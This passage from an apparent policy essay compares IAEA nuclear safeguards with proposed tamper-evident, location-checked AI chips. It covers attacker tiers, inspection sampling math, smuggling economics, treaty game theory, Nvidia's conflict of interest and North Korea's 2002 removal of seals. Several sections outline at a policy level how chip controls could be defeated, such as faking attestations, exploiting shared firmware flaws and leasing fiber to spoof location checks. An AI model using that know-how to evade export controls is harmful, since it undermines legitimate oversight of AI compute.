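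A state could therefore work on an IAEA device in private for a long time, with the help of a national laboratory. It could also practise, since some of the agency's seals are commercial products. The IAEA plans for this by having an independent body look for weaknesses in its seals and unattended monitors. But the state has to return the seal, and even if an operator has worked on it for six months, it still has to pass inspection by someone who has a picture of the scratches inside.

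A chip's buyer normally doesn't have to return anything. If the buyer ruins a chip while studying it, they can write it off as a failure and try again on another. Cankaya points out that attackers can rehearse in secret on replicas of a verification system, then use only the attacks that worked reliably. With chips, they don't need a replica, because they can practise on the product itself. The owner also controls the power, cooling and network connection that the monitoring function needs.

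The chip's verifier does have one advantage over the IAEA, which is that it could influence the enclosure's design. Smartt and Gastelum distinguish enclosures that inspectors own, which they can customize, from those that the facility owns, where standard designs or rules against new coatings may limit what inspectors can add. The IAEA often has to use a cask that somebody else designed. A government could require a chipmaker to build protection into every chip before selling it, so that the owner's enclosure would follow the verifier's specification.

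A government can also try to keep chips in the hands of companies it trusts. In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer was headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. A customer who rents chips from a US cloud company never touches them and would need help from the company's staff to tamper with one, but could still use the chips for forbidden work over the internet.

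### Size, number and hazard

Chips are much easier to carry off than used reactor fuel, but the difference is smaller for separated plutonium.

| | Used reactor fuel | Separated plutonium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical item | An assembly about 4 m long, weighing over half a tonne | A can of metal or oxide powder | A 1.2 kg card, or a 130 kg server with eight chips |
| Amount that matters | About two assemblies, which contain roughly 8 kg of plutonium | 8 kg | No agreed figure |
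| Danger to a thief | Lethal without heavy shielding | Dangerous mainly if inhaled | None |
| What could reveal it | Intense radiation, heat and the use of a crane | Neutrons and gamma rays | Nothing when switched off; heat and power use when running |

Eight kilograms of plutonium metal would fit in a half-litre bottle, so size alone wouldn't stop a thief. Radiation detectors at the exits might, although thick shielding can hide some nuclear material, especially highly enriched uranium.

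Nuclear work also tends to leave traces. Since the mid-1990s, the IAEA has collected environmental samples, for example by wiping surfaces inside a building, and laboratories can find tiny particles of uranium or plutonium in them. A sample with no such particles is evidence that nobody handled the material there. A training run leaves no similar residue, so inspectors who arrived a week after someone had removed the servers might find empty racks and large power cables, but nothing to show what the servers had computed.

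Chips are harder to hide in large numbers. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that leading developers typically trained their most advanced models on more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s. At eight chips per server, 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers, which weigh over 1,600 tonnes. The chips alone can draw 70 megawatts. Ansari suggests that infrared imaging could reveal an undeclared data center by its heat, and a site this size would be hard to disguise.

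Sixteen H100 cards, the limit for unmonitored chips in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, weigh about 20 kg and would fit in a large suitcase. Smugglers can move chips in small batches and assemble them later. While the chips are switched off, they give off no heat and can't respond to a location check.

### Security designed for a different attacker

O'Gara and colleagues write that designers of chip security have mostly tried to protect a device's users, for example by keeping their data private. When a government uses the chip to check compliance, the attacker may be the user, who owns the chip and has physical access to it.

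A bank that uses confidential computing on a rented cloud server wants to keep its data secret from the cloud company's software and from other customers. It can usually rely on the company to lock the building and screen the technicians. A regulator that uses the chip in that server to monitor the company can't rely on those protections, because the company controls who has physical access to the chip.

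Academic teams published research in 2025 and 2026 showing that people with physical access to current servers could defeat confidential computing on several makers' processors and produce false attestations. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to withstand such physical attacks. Ansari likewise describes sophisticated physical attacks as generally out of scope for these systems.

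That response is reasonable if the customer trusts the building. For chip governance, it excludes the most important attack, which is one by the device's owner. The makers could in principle design for a hostile owner, as the makers of banking modules do, but a regulator can't assume that security features already on sale would withstand one. O'Gara and colleagues recommend retesting existing components before building a governance system on them, partly because that use would make them more attractive targets.

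The owner's chances of defeating a chip's protection may also improve with time. O'Gara and colleagues report that some of the laboratory instruments used to study and alter chips are getting cheaper. Governments could hardly ban them, because chipmakers need similar instruments to find out why their products fail. If a chip stays in service for five years, its protection has to withstand whatever an attacker can buy in the fifth year, whereas the IAEA can switch to a better seal on its next visit.

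### Three tiers of attacker

Ansari argues that it makes little sense to call a device "tamper-proof" without saying who is attacking it, and divides potential attackers into three tiers.

Commercial actors want to avoid licensing costs or reporting requirements. Ansari expects them mainly to look for weaknesses in software and firmware, or to disguise their work, and thinks existing techniques could in principle stop much of this. For example, an H100 already checks that its firmware has a valid signature. This check makes cheating harder, but it doesn't protect the chip from physical tampering.

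Well-resourced non-state groups can also attack the hardware, especially if they operate in a country whose authorities leave them alone. Ansari expects them to attack selected chips rather than work on an industrial scale. Such groups are a particular concern for the proposal to scatter thousands of small security circuits across a chip. Each circuit would have about 40,000 transistors, and Ansari doubts that this is enough to include protection against physical attacks, judging by experience with smartcards and payment terminals. But doubling the size of each circuit might take up little of the chip, since 10,000 of the larger circuits would use only about 1% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

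States have specialized laboratories that can alter or reverse-engineer individual chips. Ansari thinks doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible even for a state, and worries more about a state secretly changing a chip's design or manufacture, which could affect an entire production run.

Tamper evidence is little help against a change made at the factory. A seal's reference photograph can't show what happened before it was taken, and a chip that left the factory with a hidden flaw would look untouched at every later inspection. O'Gara and colleagues add that such changes become harder to find as chips grow more complex, although attackers also find it harder to locate a particular security feature. Cankaya's design is the strictest, since neither side trusts a processor made or assembled outside its own country, even if inspectors have examined it.

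Ansari concludes that chip security doesn't have to be perfect. For commercial and non-state attackers, cheating should cost more than complying. For states, tampering should leave evidence that someone can find later, as it does under IAEA safeguards. Petrie and colleagues set a higher standard for their FlexHEG enclosure, which they want to withstand even highly motivated governments.

### When nobody examines the chip

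Tamper evidence is useful only if an inspector looks for it. IAEA safeguards supply the inspector, but export controls often don't.

In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at its customer's sites, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors say the machines were dummies and the real servers had already gone to China. Even if every real server had come with a perfect tamper-evident enclosure, any evidence of tampering would have been in China too, where neither the auditors nor the Commerce Department could inspect it.

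Other cases suggest this is a common problem. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes an indictment against the owner of a San Gabriel Valley technology company over servers that allegedly went to China. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Taiwan have charged nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips, 74 of which allegedly entered China. If the allegations are true, nobody would have presented those servers for inspection.

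A missing server can still be useful evidence. If a government has a complete list of chips and can require the owner to produce any of them, it can act when the owner fails to produce one, even without knowing whether anyone has opened it. Ansari lists inconsistencies in a chip registry among the ways to detect tampering by a state. In such cases, the evidence comes from the inventory and the owner's duty to present the chip, and the enclosure adds little.

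Ansari's tiers describe what attackers can do, but how much they mind getting caught also matters. O'Gara and colleagues use three categories from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues. In a "minimally adversarial" setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. In a "covertly adversarial" setting, they will spend much more but still want to stay hidden. In an "openly adversarial" setting, they don't care who finds out. A state that wants to stay in a treaty is probably covertly adversarial. The final user of a smuggled chip, outside the reach of US law, may have little reason to hide damage to the chip's enclosure.

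| Situation | Who examines the chips | Could tamper evidence be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data center under a treaty | Inspectors, on repeated visits | Yes, if they can recognize the tampering |
| Licensed buyer with regular audits | Auditors, if the buyer presents the chips | Only for chips that are still there |
| Smuggled chips | Nobody | No |
| State that has expelled inspectors | Nobody | No |

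Ansari's standard therefore suits treaties much better than export controls. Ansari's example of a state attacker is a treaty signatory that attacks its own chips. A state that obtains smuggled chips has never agreed to let anyone inspect them. It also has the best laboratories, so the chip would have to resist the attack or stop working when it happened.

### One flaw in many chips

Ansari is probably right that a state wouldn't want to alter thousands of chips in a laboratory, but it might not have to. Chips of the same model share a design, so if a laboratory studies a few and finds a weakness in software they all run, the state may be able to exploit it on the rest without opening them.

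Games consoles have had this problem for years, because some owners want to run software that the manufacturer forbids. In 2018, security researchers published a flaw in the Nvidia chip inside the Nintendo Switch. The faulty code was in permanent memory, so Nintendo couldn't correct it in the nearly 18 million consoles it had already sold. Researchers have also repeatedly found weaknesses in SGX, Intel's system for protecting individual programs. Ansari cites these weaknesses as a warning that such protection is hard to make robust.

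Giving every chip its own device key limits the damage if an attacker extracts one key. It doesn't help much if a shared flaw lets the attacker extract keys quickly, or make a chip sign false statements without revealing its key.

Seals of one type also share a design, and someone who learns to open one without leaving a trace has learned something about the others. That is how the Los Alamos team could defeat every seal design it studied. The difference is that an operator has to repeat the work on each seal by hand, match its particular markings and avoid any cameras. Suppose the operator has a 95% chance of getting away with it each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance of getting away with it on 50 seals is

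0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

An attacker who has found a reliable software flaw can use it on 50 chips or 50,000 with little additional risk per chip. A physical attack that takes a day of laboratory work per chip would be more like the attack on seals. An estimate of the cost of defeating one chip can therefore mislead a regulator unless it separates the cost of finding an attack from the cost of repeating it. If finding a flaw costs $10 million and using it costs $10 per chip, the average cost across 100,000 chips is $110 per chip.

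The verifier can sometimes repair a shared flaw remotely. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could require a firmware update regularly, such as every three months, and block the AI chip if the update didn't arrive. A flaw in the firmware might then last only until the next update, provided someone reported it and the attacker hadn't used it to disable the updates. A flaw in the circuits or in permanent memory could remain for the life of the chip. Ansari notes that the owner may similarly have to replace hardware with built-in cryptography if researchers break the cryptographic method.

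Another defense is to rely on more than one design, as the IAEA does when it pairs a seal with a camera. Cankaya proposes something similar for the network taps that would record a data center's traffic. Several simple processors from different suppliers would compute the same hash, and the verifier would compare the results. An attacker would have to make all of them produce the same false hash. This redundancy is much easier to build into a few taps on a building's cables than into every AI chip, where each additional processor takes up space and adds cost.

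### How many chips to examine

Where inspectors do have access, they needn't examine every chip. Suppose a fraction *f* of the chips are altered, and an examination has a probability *p* of recognizing an altered chip. A chip chosen at random then has a probability *f* × *p* of revealing the cheating, and a probability 1 − *fp* of revealing nothing. If inspectors examine *n* chips, the probability that at least one reveals the cheating is

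detection probability = 1 − (1 − *fp*)ⁿ

This is the rule for finding dummy servers, adjusted for imperfect examinations. It assumes that inspectors choose the chips at random from a much larger group and that each examination succeeds or fails independently of the others.

If 1% of the chips are altered and inspectors examine 300, the result for a perfect examination is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 1)³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

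If the examination recognizes an altered chip only 30% of the time, the result is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.3)³⁰⁰ ≈ 59%

To get back to 95%, inspectors would have to examine about 1,000 chips, or about 500 if they doubled the reliability of the examination to 60%. They could also use the weaker examination on a new random sample of 300 chips at each of four visits over the year. If the altered chips stay in place, this would give inspectors about a 97% chance of finding at least one.

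The assumption of independence may overstate the inspectors' chance of detecting an alteration. If an attacker has altered every chip in the same way, an examination that misses one may miss them all. If 30% is instead the chance that the inspectors' method works on this kind of alteration at all, examining more chips helps very little.

| Chips examined | Examination always works | Each examination has an independent 30% chance | 30% chance that the method works at all |
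|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% | 19% |
| 300 | 95% | 59% | 29% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 30% |

Inspectors could improve the odds in the last column by using several unrelated methods. They could also measure *p*, which is still a guess for AI chips, by having a separate team secretly alter some chips and checking how many the examination finds.

Sampling also works only if the altered chips can end up in the sample. An owner who can choose which 300 chips to present will present 300 unaltered ones, so *f* and the detection probability are both zero for that sample. The verifier needs the full inventory, must choose the chips itself, and must prevent the owner from swapping them before the examination. Even then, the sample will not include smuggled chips.

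Cost may also limit the number of chips inspected. Inspectors could check signatures and look for damage to an enclosure without harming the chip, but Ansari also mentions cross-section analysis, which means cutting a chip open. At about $31,000 for an H100, cutting open 300 chips, or 0.3% of those at a site with 100,000, would destroy $9.3 million worth of equipment. The IAEA's metal cap seals are also single-use, but they are cheap enough for the agency to use thousands a year.

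## What each adversary gains by cheating

How hard someone will work to defeat a chip's protection depends partly on what they stand to gain. A cloud company whose business depends on licensed chips may not attempt even an easy attack, while a smuggler may profit from an expensive one. The table compares four parties who might cheat.

| Party | Gain from cheating | Loss if caught | Does detection alone deter? |
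|---|---|---|---|
| State under nuclear safeguards | A weapon, once it has enough material | Trade, standing, perhaps the facilities themselves | Often, if it expects other states to react |
| Smuggler | A profit on every server | The goods, future supply, perhaps liberty | Only if it comes early and the law can reach the smuggler |
| Buyer cut off from legal supply | Computing power | Very little | No |
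| State in a possible AI treaty | A lead over its rivals | The rivals' restraint | Sometimes, because the rivals can respond in kind |

### The state under safeguards

A state that secretly removes 1 kg of plutonium has broken its agreement with the IAEA but still can't make a bomb. Almost all of the gain comes when it has enough for one weapon, which is roughly the amount the IAEA calls a significant quantity. If inspectors notice the loss at 3 kg, the state faces the consequences without having gained a weapon.

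Early detection deters cheating only because the state expects a reaction, and some states are willing to face one. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 anyway.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how well verification had worked under nonproliferation treaties, arms limits and test bans. The strongest system of each kind had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker predecessors did worse. The IAEA's earlier system repeatedly missed undeclared sites, and Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. This record is encouraging about detection but is weaker evidence of deterrence, since nobody knows how many other states considered cheating and decided against it.

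### What a diverted server sells for

A smuggler can sell servers one at a time, so there is no minimum quantity to collect. Sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million for a server with Nvidia's B300 chips in November 2026, or five to six times the US price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). That implies a US price of about $600,000 and a gap of $2.8 million, or $350,000 for each of the server's eight chips. A single smuggler is unlikely to keep the whole gap, because $3.4 million is the top asking price and several middlemen may take a share.

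Suppose a smuggler makes a profit *G* if a sale succeeds and loses *L* if the authorities intervene first. If the chance of being caught is *q*, smuggling pays on average when

*q* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

A smuggler who stands to make $2.8 million per server and lose only the $600,000 server breaks even when customs officers seize about 82% of shipments (2.8 ÷ 3.4). Lowering that break-even rate to 10% would require a loss equivalent to about $25 million per server. A company's co-founder may well consider prison a loss that large, but the threat of prison matters less to a broker whom US courts can't reach.

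The sum also holds only if the authorities act before the buyer pays. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people over exports that allegedly ran from October 2022 to July 2025. Rajaraman and colleagues note that in this case and a later one, investigators worked out what had happened from shipping and payment records, months or years afterward. A location check could cut that delay to days. A smuggler who had already been paid would keep the money from the first shipment but might be unable to make a second.

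Enforcement raises the reward for smugglers who continue. James (2026) reported in June, in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, that servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price in China after a crackdown on smuggling, to as much as $82,000. TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* describes sellers who changed their routes and began sending shipments through Europe in late 2025. Higher prices are partly a success for export controls, because a Chinese developer gets fewer chips for its money, but they also fund better methods of evasion.

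For most controls in this field, nobody has published an estimate of the cost of defeating them. Petrie and Aarne couldn't give one for tamper-responding enclosures. At the November prices, the price gap would cover an attack on an enclosure costing up to $350,000 per chip.

Brass and Aarne priced one attack: leasing unused optical fiber to fool a lenient location check. At their rates, a straight line of about 870 miles from Shanghai to Osaka would cost between $87,000 and $1.3 million a month. The gap on a single B300 server would cover at least two months, and the same line could serve hundreds of servers. A strict time limit would still defeat the attack.

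### The buyer cut off from legal supply

The United States bars sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B300, and its newer Rubin chips to China. In 2026 it began allowing sales of the less powerful H200 and took 25% of the proceeds. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that US conditions have complicated approvals and that Beijing is hesitant to buy.

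Chinese companies have had other ways to use the best chips. Many rented them in third countries, and Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that both companies had Chinese owners. A location check would pass a chip in Thailand or California.

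Some chips do seem to enter China. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had built a model with thousands of chips that smugglers dismantled abroad and brought in. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called it far-fetched. In November 2026, Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* described researchers finding signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such signs are better evidence of use than of smuggling, since a rented chip might leave the same traces.

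A buyer in China has little to fear from detection. China doesn't treat buying the chips as a crime, and GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) describes the trade as an ordinary market with middlemen and repair shops. The United States can threaten to cut off a buyer's supply only if the buyer still has a supply to lose.

That threat may have weakened in November 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. Sellers soon offered thousands of B300s meant for data centers serving Chinese customers, according to *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). The rule closed a way for Chinese companies to use chips that stayed outside China, where the chips' owners had a business to protect. It also put many chips up for resale when Chinese buyers had fewer alternatives to smuggling.

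*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) draws a similar distinction between sellers and users. Location checks could deter a licensed recipient from reselling chips, but not a determined user who already has them beyond the authorities' reach. A control aimed at that user has to make the chips less useful. One option in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that nobody can link diverted chips into a large training cluster. Another is to make chips depend on regular approval, which the authorities could withhold after a diversion.

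### How many chips would matter

A training run is closer to a bomb than to a smuggler's trade, because it needs a large quantity in one place, or at least working together. If a run needs *C* operations, each chip sustains *r* operations per second and the developer has *t* seconds, the number of chips is

*N* = *C* ÷ (*r* × *t*)

A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 H100s, a chip Nvidia announced in 2022. Ansari notes that some researchers want to raise the EU's threshold to that number of operations. In large training runs, an H100 sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly 40% of its peak in a common 16-bit number format. Over 90 days, that comes to about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations per chip.

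The B300 dates from 2025 and is still among Nvidia's most advanced chips. Its peak in the same format is about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 40% of that is 9 × 10¹⁴.

| | H100 (2022) | B300 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per chip in 90 days | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 7.0 × 10²¹ |
| Chips for a 10²⁶-operation run | About 32,000 | About 14,300 |
| Eight-chip servers | About 4,000 | About 1,800 |
| Chips if the run takes a year | About 7,900 | About 3,500 |

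Training in an 8-bit format could cut these numbers by up to about half. A threshold set as a number of chips would therefore go out of date with every new generation, unlike the 8 kg threshold for plutonium.

At $3.4 million each, 1,800 smuggled B300 servers would cost about $6 billion, compared with about $1.1 billion at US prices. A large company or a state could pay that, although sellers might struggle to supply so many. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. That many H100s in a single cluster would have been enough for four such runs at once, but the smuggled chips were probably a mix of models spread among many buyers.

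One eight-chip B300 server would need about 440 years to finish the same run, so losing it hardly matters to a verifier concerned only with very large training runs. But a smuggler can still make $2.8 million from that server, and the next 1,800 could be smuggled too. The verifier has to care about small losses mainly because they add up, which is also why the IAEA cares about protracted diversion.

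The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose has this problem because of its allowance of 16 unmonitored H100s. Someone would have to combine about 2,000 such allowances to complete the run in 90 days. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to watch the black market, including repair shops and other places where chips might accumulate. They would also use whistleblowers and have officials pose as buyers or sellers. They would use location tracking through chip firmware only as a supplement.

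### The state inside an AI treaty

A state that secretly broke an AI treaty would want a lead over its rivals, perhaps a more capable model. If the rivals found out, they would probably stop complying too. Whether that prospect deters cheating depends on how much the state values a lead compared with mutual restraint.

Baker mentions two standard models of such a choice, the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one state in an assurance game.

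| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

This state likes mutual restraint best, and would race only out of fear that its rival was racing. If it assigns probability *p* to the rival holding back, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above two-thirds. Good monitoring could raise the state's confidence in its rival's restraint from 50% to 90%, and so change its decision from racing to restraint without any threat of a penalty.

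Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The state does better by racing whatever it believes about its rival, so reassurance isn't enough. Detection can still deter it if the rival responds by racing too. The state would then get 5 until the rival finds out and 2 afterward, an average below the 4 it gets from mutual restraint if discovery comes in the first two-thirds of the period. Late discovery would deter less in reality than in this game, because the state would keep the AI model it had trained.

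Baker adds that weak monitoring can encourage cheating, because each state has more reason to cheat first in case the other does. Nuclear states face similar fears, but a state that learns of a rival's undeclared centrifuge plant may have months before the rival has a weapon. Nobody has established a comparable warning time for AI.

Some parties may not care whether they are caught. Petrie and colleagues propose automatic enforcement in the chip partly to constrain such parties, for example terrorist groups indifferent to punishment and powerful states able to resist it. This enforcement would work only on chips that had the mechanism.

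### The chipmaker's conflict of interest

In most proposals the chipmaker would write the monitoring software and keep the list of public keys, and it might run the landmark servers. It also gets paid for chips that smugglers later divert. CAIS Action Fund quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable".

Nvidia profits less from smuggling than black-market prices suggest, because it receives the ordinary price and middlemen take the markup. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said demand far exceeded supply. If so, Nvidia could have sold most diverted chips to other buyers, and smuggling brings it little gain to offset the legal risk. But demand may not always exceed supply. Under a strict check, Nvidia could also lose customers in Southeast Asia that look legitimate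 but whose real business is resale.

Nvidia has played down smuggling in the past. After B300s turned up in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. When Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025, it would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A year later, Jensen Huang told senators that the software was meant to help detect and prevent smuggling (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

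Senators from both parties pressed Huang on the conflict. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told the hearing that "Profit will never come before patriotism" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of boosting profits for years by putting national security at risk (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

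Huang replied in his statement that no company could stop smuggling alone. He listed a new chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on export controls. Nvidia has also started to restrict its customers. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes a quota under which 51% of its partners' business must be non-Chinese, and Stan relays a report that Nvidia halted server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. These steps probably reduced Nvidia's sales, though it took them under heavy political pressure.

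Huang also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips "to any customer it believed was diverting" them. A company that runs few checks will rarely have reason to believe that a customer is diverting chips. If only Nvidia saw the results of location checks, it would also decide how hard to look for evidence against its own customers. The Commerce Department could avoid this by receiving the signed replies directly, or by paying an independent company to run the landmark servers.

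### Backdoors and kill switches

Nvidia's position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a device. The company has a serious argument, which starts from the fact that hospitals, banks and governments increasingly depend on systems that run on its chips. If one government could disable the chips, so could anyone who stole its keys, bribed its staff or found a flaw in the mechanism. Because many chips share a design, an attacker might shut down thousands at once. Honest customers would always bear that risk, while a well-equipped smuggler might remove the mechanism.

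Opponents of chip tracking often cite the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in the 1990s. The government would have held keys to read users' messages. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a dishonest user could keep the encryption and block the government's access. The device would thus have exposed law-abiding users without reliably catching its intended targets, and the government abandoned it.

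CAIS Action Fund replies that a location ping has none of these powers. It only places the chip within about 50 miles, and it can't read data or slow the chip down. The maker can add it through a software update that the owner controls. Nvidia itself has written that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors."

This is a good answer for pings, but the group overstates its case when it says the Chip Security Act forbids kill switches. The Act just doesn't require them. The group's answer on privacy is also hard to reconcile with its argument that chip companies profit from smuggling, because it reassures owners that those same companies would keep location data to themselves unless there was a problem to report.

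Smugglers will switch the check off if owners are able to, but a check that owners can't switch off no longer fits Nvidia's description of a harmless feature. A legal rule could let owners switch it off but require them to explain why a chip has stopped answering. The chip would keep working, and a licensed company would still have a reason to keep the check on. The rule would not affect a buyer in Shenzhen who has no obligation to explain.

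Nvidia's objection applies much more strongly to the FlexHEG design, which could include operating licences and could block a chip that had missed a firmware update. In ordinary language that is a kill switch, even if the maker documents it openly. Petrie and colleagues try to limit the danger by publishing the design for audit and letting a group of states control the rules. Those measures guard against secret or one-sided use, but a flaw in the update system could still stop many chips at once.

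### China's questions in 2025

Foreign buyers must decide whether to believe such assurances. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for sale in China under US export rules. The agency cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. The most prominent such proposal was the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced two months earlier.

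Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and published its "No backdoors" statement a few days later. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September they reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. A year later, Beijing was still hesitant about the H200.

China's government did not publicly show that a backdoor existed. It also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a reason to raise the alarm whether or not it believed the allegation. Other buyers in China were paying several times the US price for smuggled Nvidia hardware, which suggests that they were less worried than their government. The episode is still a warning about tracking laws, because a bill that had not passed gave Beijing a plausible argument against US chips.

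US trade groups fear the same reaction elsewhere. CAIS Action Fund quotes the Information Technology Industry Council's warning that tracking requirements could "make U.S. semiconductor companies less competitive". CAIS Action Fund disagrees and, like the bill's sponsors, expects tracking to allow larger exports. A buyer who would otherwise get no chips might readily accept tracking, but one who could buy an untracked chip of similar quality might not.

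### Who reads the device

An IAEA camera in Malaysia and a US location check on Malaysian servers could collect equally modest information, but Malaysia's position is very different in each case. Malaysia is a member of the IAEA, negotiated its own safeguards agreement, votes in the agency's General Conference and can object to particular inspectors. It also benefits from inspections in neighbouring countries, which reassure it that its neighbours aren't building nuclear weapons. Although the five recognized nuclear-weapon states accept far less inspection, each state under safeguards gets something in return.

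Malaysia would learn nothing about anyone else's chips from a check that only the US government could read. The US government would also set the rules, and it can change them quickly. The Commerce Department announced its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026 and put it into effect three days later. If chips enforced such rules themselves, a foreign data center might have three days to find new customers before its equipment stopped working. By contrast, when the IAEA wanted broader powers after its failure in Iraq, it had to ask states to sign an additional agreement, and some never have.

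States have accepted intrusive monitoring on those terms. Baker points out that nearly all states disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The two countries did this without an international agency, but each could inspect the other.

Having an international agency read the monitoring device wouldn't remove every suspicion. The IAEA relies partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites, and in 1999 US officials acknowledged that American spies had worked under cover of a separate UN inspection team in Iraq. Rival states would probably want to examine the device as well as the agency reading it, which is why Petrie and colleagues also propose that all parties monitor the device's supply chain.

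## What follows a broken seal or a silent chip

Even if rival states trusted the same monitoring device, they would have to agree on what to do when it reported a problem. The IAEA has a procedure that starts with a question to the operator and can end in the UN Security Council. Chip regulators could act much faster, and under some proposals the chip itself would impose the penalty.

### From an anomaly to a finding

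An anomaly is an unusual condition that diversion could produce, or that keeps inspectors from ruling diversion out. A detached seal is an anomaly, and so is a camera that recorded nothing for a week. The IAEA can respond in steps:

1. Inspectors ask the operator or the state for an explanation, and compare it with plant records and other devices.
2. They measure the material again.
3. If doubts remain, the agency asks for more information or access. It can request a special inspection, which goes beyond the routine visits.
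4. The Director General, who heads the agency, reports the problem to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states.
5. The Board can find the state in non-compliance, call on it to put things right and refer the case to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

Suppose a camera over a spent-fuel pond fails for three weeks. Inspectors count the 1,200 assemblies the operator declared and check that they are real fuel. If all 1,200 are there, the agency has a new baseline from that day. Someone could have removed an assembly and returned it during the gap, but nobody can have dissolved one for its plutonium, because it would no longer be in the pond. By recounting, inspectors can therefore answer the most important question, whether any of the fuel was dissolved for plutonium, provided the material is still there and they can reach it.

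A recount is less useful for establishing what happened earlier. In May 1994, North Korea hastily unloaded the fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* explains that the agency needed to know whether this was the reactor's first core, as the government claimed. If it wasn't, the earlier fuel could have supplied undeclared plutonium. The way the operators unloaded the rods made that impossible to check, even though the rods were still there to count.

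The Board can find a state in non-compliance without proving diversion, so a state that refuses access can't defend itself by pointing to the lack of proof. On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the same resolution found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion".

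### North Korea cuts the seals

The Board first referred North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993, after the country refused a special inspection. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its reactor and reprocessing plant, and IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. In late 2002, the United States said North Korea had acknowledged a secret enrichment program, the fuel oil deliveries promised under the agreement stopped, and the agreement collapsed.

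On 12 December, North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras, and warned that it would otherwise act alone. The agency proposed an urgent meeting of technical experts. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002) records what happened next:

- On 21 December, North Korea cut most of the seals at the reactor and interfered with the surveillance equipment.
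- On 22 December, it cut every seal and disabled every camera at the spent-fuel pond, which held more than 8,000 fuel rods.
- Over the next two days, it did the same at the reprocessing plant, where it could extract plutonium from those rods.
- On 27 December, it told the agency that the inspectors had to leave. The last two were due to go on 31 December.

The inspectors saw much of this. Another IAEA account describes North Korean staff covering the cameras and turning them to the wall. The inspectors recovered the recordings from 15 cameras, along with the broken seals. These could help document the freeze up to its last days, but nothing recorded what happened to the rods afterward.

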